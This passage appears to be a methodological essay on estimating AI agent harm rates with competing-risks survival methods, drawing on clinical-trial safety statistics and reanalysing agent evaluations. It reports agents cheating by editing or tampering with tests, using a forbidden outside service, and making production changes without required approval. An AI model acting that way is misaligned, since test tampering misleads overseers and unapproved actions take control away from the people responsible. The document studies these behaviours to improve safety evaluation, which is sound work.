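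Bouke warns that *a*, the chance of an attempt, and *b*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, do not causally separate the model from its environment. The chance of an attempt depends on which tools the agent has and how earlier attempts turned out. After a block, some agents may give up and others may look for a way around it. The chance of success depends on which attempt the agent chooses, so a skilled agent may have a higher *b* in the same environment because it avoids routes that are sure to fail. Loosening the permissions could therefore change both *a* and *b*.

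Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by building a test in which every forbidden action appears to work. Then b = 1 and the harm hazard equals the chance of an attempt in that environment. They could also count the attempt as the harmful action and end the episode there. This measures how soon an agent first tries something forbidden, unaffected by earlier blocks, but not whether it would keep trying after being blocked. A test that blocks every forbidden action will show no harm, however often the agent tries.

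### Scenarios with different hazards

Most evaluations combine many scenarios, some more tempting than others. Suppose an agent never quits and has a constant harm hazard of 0.10 in the more tempting half of the scenarios and zero in the rest. At step 1, the pooled hazard is 0.050. Harm ends episodes only in the tempting half, so a growing share of the episodes still running come from the safe half. By step 10, the pooled hazard has fallen to 0.028, although the agent has not become more careful in any scenario.

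If episodes can end in only one way, mixing scenarios with constant hazards can make the pooled hazard fall but never rise. If the agent can also quit, the pooled harm hazard can rise. For example, if it quits the safe scenarios with probability 0.30 per step, those episodes end faster than the tempting ones, and the pooled harm hazard rises from 0.050 to 0.091 by step 10. An evaluator might mistake this for the agent becoming more harmful under pressure.

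The cumulative incidence is still correct for this mix of scenarios and this budget, but the trend in the pooled hazard may not continue with a longer budget or hold for a different set of scenarios.

### The dispute over declining hazards

Researchers have run into this problem with data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents. METR records how long people need for each task and reports a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The data concern failure at ordinary tasks, not harm.

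Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute of work a person would need. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success. Under this model, the task length for 80% success is about 0.32 times the length for 50% success. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

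Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to the same kind of data. Its shape parameter is one if the hazard is constant, below one if it falls and above one if it rises. The estimate was below one for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton was cautious about the result because longer tasks in the data are also harder, and the Weibull fitted only about as well as METR's own curve. But the result convinced Ord, who withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

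Ord may have conceded too much. A footnote in the original paper had already explained that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the hazard across the set will appear to decline even when it is constant within each task. Hamilton's result is what one would expect in that case. METR's data also record only whether an agent succeeded, not when in a task it failed, and each task has a single length. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, as a chess rating measures a player's strength. On that view, a curve of success against task length need not describe a hazard.

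Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the claim in the footnote. If tasks differ by a constant multiple of a shared hazard, a fitted Weibull shape is only a lower limit on the shape within each task, so a fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within tasks. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard, yet the fitted shape was 0.53.

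### What repeated runs can add

Running the same scenario more than once provides some of the missing information. In the mixed example above, 67.4% of episodes get through ten steps without harm, and the chance that two runs of the same scenario both do so is 56.1%. When both do, the scenario is probably a safe one. If every scenario instead had the same declining hazard, the two runs would be independent, and the chance would be only 45.5% (the square of 67.4%). A single run of each scenario gives the same curve in both cases.

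Zhao derives a general rule for Weibull hazards. If S(t) is the chance that one run succeeds at a task of length t, and k is the shape within tasks, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is

$$m_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}t).$$

Two runs have twice the total hazard of one run of the same length. A single run reaches that total on a task twice as long if the hazard is constant, less than twice as long if it rises, and more than twice as long if it falls. Comparing the curve for repeated runs with the curve for longer tasks therefore gives k.

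The method gave no evidence of declining hazards in any of Zhao's main analyses of METR's repeated runs. It pointed to rising hazards for the five most capable models in the older data release. Results from the newer release were less clear. Three of the five leading models that Zhao could check in the same way showed a rise, but none of ten did when the analysis used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method requires repeated runs to be independent. If runs launched together share a fault, their outcomes match too often, which makes the hazard appear to rise, so Zhao also compared runs launched at different times.

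### Checkpoints and the four experiments

Even repeated runs can show what happens within a task only if the early part of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and proves that final outcomes usually cannot show whether it holds. If success falls with task length, a single survival curve always fits the results, whatever happened during the tasks. Testing the assumption requires a fixed checkpoint, such as whether a run is still correct after 24 steps, in tasks of different lengths that begin alike.

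Zhao ran four preregistered experiments of this kind. The model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to calculate a chain of values in which each step used the previous result. The short task was the first half of the long one. Each experiment used 100 new chains, and the model attempted each chain eight times at each length.

| Experiment | Model | Checkpoint | Short-task advantage (95% interval) |
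|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | Step 24 of 24 or 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | Step 24 of 24 or 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | Step 24 of 24 or 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | Step 24 of 24 or 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | Step 48 of 48 or 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

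The prefix assumption failed every time it was tested. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when those were the whole task, but only 573 of 800 did when another 24 steps followed. In the replication with recommended settings, the failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when they ended a short task and 13.4% when they fell in the middle of a long one.

In the experiment on the cause, Qwen3-8B received the long lists but had to give only the first 24 values. The longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, while asking for more values made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half the effect, and asking for more values also seemed to matter. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and set the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short task.

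Zhao also checked for a rising hazard within the long runs alone, without the prefix assumption. If the average hazard does not rise, the chance of getting 48 steps right must be at least the square of the chance of getting 24 right. In the pilot, the chance for 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points below that square, and it was below the square in the other experiments too. The hazard therefore rose within at least some of the chains.

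These were calculations by two fairly small models with no tools and no opportunity for harm, so the effects may differ in size for agents, but the warning about design still applies. Giving an agent more steps on the same scenario is different from giving it a longer scenario, where even the first few steps may go differently. A log that records the step of every harmful action already contains the checkpoints that METR's data lack. To test the prefix assumption, evaluators would also need versions of a scenario that begin identically and differ in length. They would still need repeated runs of each scenario to separate a change in the agent from a change in the mix of scenarios.

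### Intervals that resample whole scenarios

Differences between scenarios also affect how precise an estimate is. Suppose evaluators draw 20 scenarios from the half-tempting, half-safe population above and run each 50 times for ten steps. The expected harm rate is 32.6%. If they treat the 1,000 episodes as independent, they get a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The true standard error is about 7.4 points, because the result depends mainly on how many of the 20 scenarios are tempting. Running each scenario 5,000 times would reduce the standard error only to 7.3 points, whereas using 80 scenarios would halve it.

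A *cluster bootstrap* accounts for this. The analyst draws 20 scenarios at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and keeps every episode of each scenario drawn. If a scenario comes up twice, its episodes count twice. The analyst computes the Aalen–Johansen estimate from each of perhaps 1,000 draws, and the middle 95% of these estimates forms the interval. To compare two models on the same scenarios, the analyst should use the same draws for both, so that a draw with many tempting scenarios affects both estimates.

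Scenarios may be related, for example when evaluators write ten versions of one story. The analyst should then resample whole families of scenarios, as Zhao did with METR's tasks. The newer METR release has 228 tasks but only 79 families. For some models in the older release, the usable tasks came from as few as five families, which is too few for a reliable bootstrap.

Resampling scenarios suits evaluators who want to generalize to other scenarios of the same kind. If they care only about the 20 they have, they can keep all 20 in every draw and resample the runs within each, which gives a much narrower interval. A developer who cites that interval as evidence about deployment assumes that users will bring the same 20 scenarios in the same proportions.

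## How large the errors are in clinical trial data

Invented examples can explain how an error arises, but real data are needed to show how large it usually is. Drug safety researchers have measured the same errors in data from clinical trials. A patient in a trial may die or stop treatment before a particular side effect appears, much as an agent may quit before doing any harm. Other patients are censored because the trial ends while they are still under observation.

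### Seventeen trials and six estimates

The largest comparison of the estimators comes from the SAVVY project, in which Stegherr and colleagues pooled results from 17 randomized trials, 12 of them in cancer. Nine drug companies and an academic trial center supplied the trials, which had between 200 and 7,171 patients each and covered 186 types of adverse event in total. An adverse event is any unwanted medical event during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it.

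The researchers counted death as a competing event, along with anything else related to the disease or treatment that ended the recording of adverse events, such as stopping the drug early. For an average type of adverse event, 52.6% of patients on the experimental treatment had a competing event first. Another 31.5% had neither kind of event before observation ended.

The project compared six estimates of the probability of each adverse event by the end of follow-up, with the Aalen–Johansen estimate as the benchmark. Two of them convert a rate, the number of adverse events divided by the total time patients spent at risk, to a probability by assuming that the rate is constant. Only one of these two accounts for competing events, by using their rate as well.

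| Estimate | Average ratio to Aalen–Johansen (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Simple proportion | 0.972 (0.965 to 0.980) |
| Constant rates, with competing events | 1.130 (1.112 to 1.150) |
| Aalen–Johansen, with only death as a competing event | 1.170 (1.145 to 1.195) |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier | 1.214 (1.184 to 1.245) |
| Constant rate, without competing events | 2.097 (1.994 to 2.205) |

The simple proportion was about 3% too low on average, and one minus Kaplan–Meier was about 21% too high. The estimate that assumed a constant hazard and ignored competing events was more than twice the benchmark. Including competing events while still assuming constant hazards cut the excess to 13%. In these trials, ignoring competing events therefore caused more error than assuming constant hazards.

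Counting only deaths as competing events removed little of the error, because far more patients stopped treatment than died. An agent evaluator would make a similar mistake by coding explicit refusals as competing events but false claims of completion as censoring.

Some errors were much larger than the averages. In one trial, three of 274 patients had a particular adverse event, so the simple proportion was 1.1%. The Aalen–Johansen estimate was 3.7%, and one minus Kaplan–Meier was 20.8%. Censoring affected only 27% of these patients, less than average, so its timing must have mattered as well as its amount. The size of the error is very uncertain because there were only three events. The interval for the ratio of 20.8% to 3.7% runs from 1.8 to 17.

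These errors can change the frequency category on a drug's label. In European product information, a side effect is "common" if it affects between 1% and 10% of patients and "very common" if it affects at least 10%. One minus Kaplan–Meier put 16 of the 186 types of event in too high a category, 14 of them in "very common" instead of "common". The constant rate without competing events did so for 38 types, while the simple proportion gave the wrong category for only two.

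### When the errors fail to cancel

One minus Kaplan–Meier overstated the risk more in the control arms of trials than in the experimental arms (the two treatment groups), so comparing the arms did not cancel the errors. In a companion paper on the same trials, Rufibach, Stegherr and colleagues (2020) found that the estimate was 19% too high on average in the experimental arms and 32% too high in the control arms, where more patients had competing events. The risk ratio, which divides the experimental arm's risk by the control arm's, was therefore about 16% too low on average. Since the experimental treatment usually carried the higher risk, this error tended to make it look too safe.

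The simple proportion was slightly too low in both arms, by 2.6% and 2.2%, so its errors did nearly cancel in the risk ratio, which averaged 0.997 times the benchmark. The worst risk ratio, however, was almost three times too high.

To see whether conclusions changed, the researchers adapted four categories that a German institute uses to assess new drugs. An effect is "major" if the whole confidence interval for the risk ratio lies above 1.33 or below 0.75, and there is "no effect" if the interval includes 1, with two grades in between. Using one minus Kaplan–Meier instead of the Aalen–Johansen estimator changed the category in 40 of 155 comparisons, 32 of them toward a weaker effect. Eight of the 34 effects that were major by the Aalen–Johansen estimator became "no effect". Using the simple proportion changed the category in 17 of 156 comparisons, nine toward a weaker effect and eight toward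 a stronger one.

In one of the 17 trials, the choice of estimator reversed the direction of the comparison. *Estimating and comparing adverse event probabilities* (Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues, 2020) describes this trial of drug combinations in 200 older patients with acute myeloid leukemia. A severe shortage of blood platelets occurred in 35 of the 96 patients whose treatment included the drug ATRA, and in 32 of the 104 others. Only eight patients in the trial were censored. At the end of follow-up, the Aalen–Johansen risk ratio was 1.16, a higher estimated risk with ATRA, but one minus Kaplan–Meier gave 0.63, a lower estimated risk. Both confidence intervals include one, so the trial did not establish an effect in either direction.

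The size of that reversal depended on the last few patients. Follow-up lasted 802 days in one arm and 980 in the other, and the final Kaplan–Meier estimates were based on very few patients still at risk. With follow-up in both arms cut off at day 802, the ratios were 1.22 by Aalen–Johansen and 1.04 by Kaplan–Meier. At day 353 they were again on opposite sides of 1 (1.19 and 0.91), while at day 67, when fewer competing events had occurred, they were nearly equal (1.39 and 1.36).

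### Correct methods that give different answers

Even sound methods sometimes led to different conclusions. Rufibach and colleagues also estimated cause-specific hazard ratios for the 94 types of adverse event with at least ten cases in each arm. For 30 of these, the hazard ratio and the Aalen–Johansen risk ratio fell into different categories. This is because the experimental treatments generally lowered the hazard of competing events, which affects how many patients eventually have an adverse event but not the hazard ratio for that event.

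Genet, Bogner and colleagues (2023) isolated this effect in *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* by simulating a new drug that doubled median survival from 10 to 20 months. They tried 400 combinations of how soon adverse events appeared in the two arms, and analyzed each with both cause-specific and Fine–Gray regression. In 114 combinations, the cause-specific analysis showed no significant difference in safety. The Fine–Gray analysis showed the new drug to be less safe in 60 of these, and its result was not more favorable to the drug than the cause-specific result in any combination. Patients on the drug lived longer, which gave side effects more time to appear. If a developer trained a model to quit less often, the model's harm rate could rise for the same reason.

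### Why early competing events matter more

SAVVY found that the Kaplan–Meier error grows with the share of patients who have a competing event, but the error also depends on when those events happen. In Espuny-Pujol's example of 30 relapses and 40 competing deaths among 100 patients, one minus Kaplan–Meier gives a relapse risk of 50% if the deaths come first, because each relapse among the remaining 60 patients counts as 1.67 relapses. If the relapses come first, each counts once and the estimate is the correct 30%.

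Espuny-Pujol proves that the error is largest when every competing event comes first. Suppose a relapse comes just before a death, and swap the two. The relapse now happens in a smaller risk set, so it counts for more and the estimate rises. Repeating such swaps eventually moves all the deaths to the front. If *N* patients have complete follow-up, $n_k$ of them have the event of interest and $n_c$ have a competing event, the largest possible excess is

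$$\frac{n_k n_c}{N(N-n_c)}.$$

For 30 relapses and 40 deaths this is 1,200/6,000, or 20 percentage points.

The *order index* summarizes the timing in one number. The analyst pairs every event of interest with every competing event (1,200 pairs here) and calculates the share of pairs in which the competing event came first. The index is zero if all the relapses come first and one if all the deaths do.

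Early quitting distorts harm estimates in the same way. In the February task, Model B tampered with the test in 10 of 100 episodes and quit in 85, always at step five. Its true harm rate is 10% in every row below.

| When Model B tampered | Order index | One minus Kaplan–Meier |
|---|---|---|
| Always before step five | 0 | 10.0% |
| Five times before and five times after | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| Always after step five | 1 | 66.7% |

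In real agent logs, harm in one episode and quitting in another will often happen at the same step. Espuny-Pujol's ordering results assume that no two events happen at the same time, so an evaluator would need a rule for ties before calculating the index.

Espuny-Pujol also applied the measures to six medical datasets that statisticians often use as test cases.

| Event of interest | Competing event | Patients with competing event | Order index | Aalen–Johansen | One minus Kaplan–Meier |
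|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, liver disease (PBC) | Liver transplant | 6% | 0.39 | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| Death from melanoma | Death from other causes | 7% | 0.53 | 33.9% | 35.5% |
| Death, liver drug trial (UDCA) | Liver transplant | 4% | 0.60 | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| Relapse of leukemia | Death before relapse | 23% | 0.60 | 36.9% | 44.7% |
| Blood disorder becoming cancer (MGUS) | Death before cancer | 60% | 0.50 | 24.1% | 38.6% |
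| Death on a transplant waiting list | Liver transplant | 77% | 0.41 | 8.1% | 16.1% |

The Kaplan–Meier overestimate ranges from 0.4 percentage points in the liver drug trial to 14.6 in the blood disorder data. In the waiting list data, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is twice the correct value.

Espuny-Pujol points to the liver drug trial and the leukemia data. Competing events made up about 40% of observed events in both, yet the excess was almost 20 times as large for leukemia, so the share of events is a poor guide to the error. But timing can't explain the gap, because the two order indexes are almost identical. A likelier reason is that few patients in the liver drug trial had any event, so only 4% had the competing event, compared with 23% of the leukemia patients.

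The proof and 80,000 simulated datasets provide better evidence for the effect of timing. At the same share of competing events, different orders of events produced markedly different errors, especially when competing events were common. The order index also helped predict how the total excess divides between the two kinds of event. A formula fitted to the simulations used the index and the total excess to predict the error for the event of interest in the six real datasets. Its predictions were off by 0.7 percentage points on average.

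### What carries over to agents

The direction of each error follows from the arithmetic, so it is the same for agents as for patients. The average sizes don't carry over to agents, because they depend on how often and how early competing events occur, and the SAVVY trials were a convenience sample, mostly from cancer research.

The 3% average error in the simple proportion came from uneven follow-up, and *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (2018) confirms that the error disappears when the data are complete and every patient has the same follow-up. Many agent evaluations meet this condition by giving every episode the same budget. If budgets vary or many runs crash, the error can return and be much larger.

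A common budget does not correct the Kaplan–Meier error, which could easily be larger for agents than for patients because two models may differ far more in how readily they quit than two trial arms differ in how many patients leave. For the hypothetical models with constant hazards, the correct ratio of A's harm to B's at 20 steps is 0.93. Kaplan–Meier nearly doubles it to 1.82, whereas the average distortion in SAVVY was 16%.

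Uneven budgets also affect the number of harmful actions per step at risk. Nabi (2026), in *Average Cause-Specific Hazard*, points out that when there are competing events, this kind of rate generally depends on the pattern of censoring unless the hazards are constant. In the earlier example of 100 episodes, the harm hazard rose from 4% to 10% over three steps. The observed rate was 12 harmful actions in 220 steps, or 5.5%. It would have been 4.4% if every episode had a budget of two steps, and 5.8% if every episode had three. Nabi proposes an average that weights the hazard at each time by the share of subjects that would still be event-free without censoring. For these episodes, it gives 5.8% over three steps, whatever the mix of budgets.

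Drug safety guidelines offer evaluators little help with handling quitting as a competing event. In a 2024 summary of the SAVVY project, Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues reviewed six prominent guidelines and found that none addressed competing events, although several suggested Kaplan–Meier or similar methods for uneven follow-up.

In an episode with a working exit, quitting also fits the definition of a competing event better than most of the competing events in SAVVY, such as stopping treatment. A patient who stops a drug can still have a heart attack the following month, but many trials no longer record it. An agent that has quit can't do harm unless somebody restarts it.

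Finally, statisticians can't rerun a patient, so with three adverse events among 274 patients they have to accept a very wide interval. An evaluator can narrow the interval by running the same scenarios another thousand times. If the test software saves its state, the evaluator can also resume the episodes that reached their budget and observe how they end. The resumed steps show how the agent would behave with a longer budget only if it didn't know about the original limit.

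## Experiments that give agents a way to stop

Researchers can offer an agent an exit, block the harmful action or make the task impossible, and then run the same model again. Most experiments of this kind from 2025 and 2026 report only one overall figure for each condition, such as a cheating rate, so readers have to work out which hazard changed.

A single change can affect several hazards, and changes made for an experiment have side effects too. Bouke links instructions and training mainly to how often an agent attempts something forbidden and how often it stops, and permissions and isolation mainly to whether an attempt succeeds. He treats all these links as tendencies.

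| Change | Hazard it most directly affects | What else it may affect |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting the agent to quit | Quitting | Harm, if the invitation also warns about risks |
| Blocking or removing the harmful action | Harm | Quitting, if the agent has nothing else left to try |
| Making the task impossible | Completion, which falls to zero | Harm and quitting, as the agent looks for another way out |
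| Removing the rules from the agent's context | Harm | Quitting, if the rules said when to stop and ask |

### Prompts that invite quitting

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models on the 144 scenarios of ToolEmu, a set of simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. In each scenario, the user makes an innocent request that leaves out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to send a Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. A language model, Qwen3-32B, simulated the tools and rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

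The researchers compared three prompts. The first did not mention quitting. The second told the agent that it could quit at any time. The third listed situations in which it had to quit, for instance if it could not rule out bad consequences for any of its possible next actions. Compared with the first prompt, the second raised safety by an average of 0.17 points. The third raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

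These averages cover very different responses. The last column of the table shows what the remaining runs must have averaged if every quit scored the full 3 points.

| Model | Safety, first prompt | Safety, third prompt | Quit, third prompt | Other runs, if every quit scored 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.008 | 2.223 | 72% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.894 | 1.866 | 58% | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.884 | 1.551 | 48% | 0.22 |
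| GPT-5 | 1.783 | 2.113 | 12% | 1.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.450 | 0.410 | 0% | 0.41 |

Claude 4 Sonnet's average score of 2.223 over 144 runs comes to about 320 points. It quit 104 runs. If each of those scored 3, they would total 312 points, leaving about eight points for the other 40 runs, or 0.20 each. A score of 0 means that the agent did something likely to cause severe harm, so in nearly every run Claude 4 Sonnet would have either quit or done something dangerous, and hardly any run would have been as moderately safe as the average suggests.

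But quits did not automatically score 3. The judge rated the tool calls the agent had carried out, so an agent that made a risky call and then quit could score less. The other runs therefore averaged at least 0.20. If the quits averaged 2.69, the other runs averaged 1.01, the same as all runs under the first prompt. So the other runs could have been much less safe than runs under the first prompt or about as safe, depending on a difference of 0.31 points in the quits' average score.

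Even 0.20 would not show that Claude 4 Sonnet became more reckless when it carried on, because it may have overlooked the danger in those 40 scenarios under either prompt. Every prompt used the same scenarios, so the scores of those 40 under the first prompt would help to tell these two explanations apart.

GPT-5's safety score rose by 0.33 although it quit only 17 tasks. For quitting alone to explain the rise, scores on those 17 tasks would have had to increase by an average of 2.8 points on a three-point scale. More likely, GPT-5 also behaved more safely in some of the runs it continued.

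The third prompt could easily have had this effect, because it combines an invitation to quit with a warning about risk. The second prompt offers the option to quit without the warning. No prompt gives the warning without mentioning the option to quit, which would show how much the warning does on its own. Bonagiri and colleagues also don't report a quit rate for the first prompt, so we can't tell how much quitting increased. Agents could end a run under any prompt by giving a final answer, and the paper describes quitting as equivalent to a final answer that declines to proceed. The invitation may therefore have made an existing exit more obvious.

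The loss of helpfulness was small, but most models had little to lose by quitting. Under the first prompt, they scored about 1 for helpfulness, which means only a small chance that the agent had achieved what the user wanted. GPT-4o still lost 0.31 points. ToolEmu's scenarios are deliberately ambiguous and risky, so the loss might be larger on ordinary tasks, where stopping is usually wrong.

### A flag that ends the run

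ImpossibleBench offers a cleaner test of an exit, because flagging a task ended the run at once. Zhong and colleagues found that the option to flag cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Suppose the exit did not change GPT-5's behavior before it raised a flag. Then the 45% of runs that would have ended in cheating without the exit, but did not with it, must all have ended in a flag. The flag rate would be higher if GPT-5 also flagged runs in which it would never have cheated. If the hazards of cheating and flagging were constant, and flagging were independent of whether GPT-5 would later have cheated, about 91% of runs would have to end in a flag.

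Apart from sampling error, a flag rate below 45% would mean that GPT-5 had also become less inclined to cheat. A higher rate would be consistent with more quitting, less inclination to cheat, or both. As Bouke notes, the study did not count flags separately, so we cannot tell from its published results which explanation is correct.

Two other experiments in the same paper give some indirect evidence. In the first, Zhong and colleagues varied the prompt on the contradictory version of LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of problems when the prompt told it to pass all the tests, but on only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed tests. For o3, the rate dropped from more than 85% to 33%. Agents in the main set-up had to work through a fixed number of turns, so quitting early cannot explain these drops, and the wording must have lowered the harm hazard itself. The flag option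 also asks the agent to look for errors in the task, so it may well have made GPT-5 less inclined to cheat as well as letting it leave.

The second experiment concerns when agents cheat. Averaged over all models, agents cheated on 33% of the contradictory SWE-bench problems when they could submit one solution, and on 38% when they could submit several and see which tests had failed, so most of the cheating did not depend on repeated failure. If GPT-5 followed this pattern, it would have to use the flag before its first submission for the flag to prevent much of its cheating. However, the two averages do not give the hazard at each submission, because an agent may behave differently on its first submission when it knows it has more.

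Both teams tested models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but results from current models would be hard to interpret for the same reason if a repeat of the experiments again reported only totals.

### Taking away the opportunity for harm

Evaluators can also limit what the agent is able to do without changing its option to stop. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell nearly to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. Making the tests readable but not editable preserved normal performance. This reduced cheating particularly well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, and less well for models that used other methods. Read-only access makes attempts to edit the tests fail, so it lowers the harm hazard even if the agent is as willing to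 cheat as before.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the opportunity for harm separately from the agent's knowledge of the rules. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on simulated workplace tasks such as sorting a mailbox or managing a software release. The agents could complete every task by permitted means, but in half the runs a forbidden action also became possible partway through. Separately, in half the runs, the earlier part of the conversation was replaced with a summary that left out the rules. The researchers also varied the pressure on the agent, for instance by adding an urgent deadline. With six kinds of task and five repetitions, there were 1,200 runs in total.

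| Runs with a violation | No forbidden action possible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules left out | 0% | 55.0% |

Each cell covers 300 runs. The zeros in the first column follow from the design, so they don't measure how willing the agents were. In the second column, the agents had the same opportunity but different information, and the rules made a large difference.

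The paper's totals by task imply that the 9.3% came entirely from one kind of task, in which an agent looking for a research file could contact an outside service that it was not allowed to use. Even with the rules intact and in view, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 each used the service in all ten runs where it was available, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in eight of ten. The other two models never used it.

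In a second set of ten tasks, agents under pressure and with a forbidden action available committed violations in 62% of 250 runs when the summary left out the rules, and in none of 250 when the rules stayed in place. On four of those tasks, the researchers also tried a summary that kept the rules. They found no violations in 100 runs, compared with 87% when the summary left the rules out, so shortening the conversation did not in itself cause the violations.

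Losing the rules may have lowered the quitting hazard as well as raised the harm hazard, because many of these rules said when to wait or ask for approval. In one task, the agent had to prepare a production system for a return to an earlier version, then wait for the release owner's approval. Without the rule, it made the change itself. An agent that follows the rule by asking for approval and stopping has quit safely. Ying and colleagues count this as a "safe terminal", the same category they use for finishing the task or reporting a block. All 250 runs with the rules in place ended in that category, and the total doesn't show how many finished the job.

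The effect of pressure was smaller and less consistent. Among runs with the rules missing and a forbidden action available, pressure raised the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7%. The rate rose from 36.7% to 63.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna but fell from 86.7% to 80.0% for MiniMax-M2.7, with only 30 runs in each condition. Pressure could raise the harm hazard, and it could also make an agent less willing to stop and ask, but these effects can't be distinguished in the combined category.

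### Attempts, effects and the ability to act

An agent may still try an action that the software blocks. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit per transfer. The rules also prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. In one version the software blocked prohibited transfers, and in another it let them through. A third version had no tools, so the model could only reply in text.

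Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules in the text-only version. Yu and colleagues report that with tools, in the scenarios that required some arithmetic, the model had an attempt rate of 82% when the software blocked violations and an effect rate of 41% when the software allowed them. They conclude that counting only completed violations underestimates the risk.

The 41% and 82% rates come from separate versions of the test, and violations in the second version should always succeed, so their ratio doesn't show that half of all attempts succeed. If the agent sees the same information in both versions until its first prohibited transfer, it should be equally likely to attempt one in each.

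The gap may be due to the denominator. The paper reports 50 runs for each type of scenario and condition but 100 for this comparison, which suggests that the 100 runs combine the two versions with tools. If Llama 3.1 broke the rules at the same rate in both versions, in 41 of 50 runs each, then 82% of the combined runs would contain an attempt and 41% a completed violation. The paper does not give enough detail to confirm this, but the figures should not be used to estimate how often a boundary stops an agent.

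*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) shows that a loss of ability can make agents look safer. It tests agents that operate phones and sorts each response at a critical moment into safe, unsafe or failing to do anything useful. On 200 cases, removing the screenshots cut the average share of unsafe responses from 13.0% to 4.1%, but raised the share in which the agent did nothing useful from 35.3% to 77.0%. Among the remaining responses, the unsafe share fell only from about 20% to 18%, so the agents did less harm mainly because they were less able to act at all.

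An agent that cannot find the right button has not decided to stop, so this is not safe quitting. But an evaluation that reports only the harm rate would show the same improvement whether the agent was unable to act or chose to stop. Better vision might restore the harm if the agent simply couldn't find the button, while an agent that stops deliberately might continue to do so.

### When the temptation arrives too late

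A test can also show no harm because the agent has dealt with the problem before the temptation appears. In July 2026, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, ran two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, on 14 office tasks at the lowest and highest of the reasoning levels they compared. The agent's goal was to complete every item in a short queue, such as a set of invoices. One item could not be completed within the rules, which required the agent to set it aside. A forbidden tool would have completed it.

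The agent did not use the forbidden tool in any of the 840 runs. In one version of the tasks, the agent received a message that using the tool would count toward its completion target. In another, it could find this out by looking up the rules. The agent learned this in 483 runs, but in 453 of them it had already set the item aside and could no longer use the tool. Only the other 30 runs tested whether the agent would resist using the tool when it knew that doing so counted.

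An agent that sets one item aside goes on to the rest of the queue, so it has not quit the episode. For this particular temptation, though, setting the item aside has the same effect as quitting and takes the run out of the risk set. With no violations in 30 runs, the 95% upper limit for the violation rate is 9.5%. The same method gives Xu and Wu's limit of 3.5% for a group of 84.

The small risk set matters most for the comparison of reasoning levels. Of the 30 runs, 28 used the highest level and two used the lowest. At the low level, the agents nearly always set the item aside before they learned that the tool would count. Two runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of almost 78%, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether less reasoning makes an agent more likely to use the forbidden tool once it knows about the incentive. The tool was available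 from the start in all 840 runs, and the agents never used it in the tasks as designed. To compare how agents at each level respond to the incentive, an evaluator would have to deliver the message before the agent reaches the item.

### Changing whether the task is possible

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, varied whether an agent could do what the user asked without causing harm. They started with 157 recorded agent runs and cut each one off at a point where the next action mattered for safety. In one example, the user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. A version with no safe way to do this might have a medical monitor running on that computer. The researchers made 1,249 test items by varying these runs, and 20 models each wrote the next thought and action.

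For the leading proprietary models, 5–7% of actions were unsafe when the agent could satisfy the request safely, and 27–40% were unsafe when it could not. For general open-weight models, the rates rose from 12–22% to 58–83%. Part of this increase follows from the definition, because doing exactly what the user asked is always unsafe when no safe path exists. An agent that behaved identically in both versions would therefore score worse in the one without a safe path.

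The design is useful for measuring hazards because every model faces the same decision after the same history, so no earlier quitting has changed which runs remain. The unsafe rate therefore resembles a harm hazard at one chosen step, although the judges also counted an action as unsafe if it merely failed to prevent the risk. To turn such rates into a cumulative incidence, an evaluator would need to know how often each model reaches that step on its own, since the design doesn't measure whether a model would have stopped earlier.

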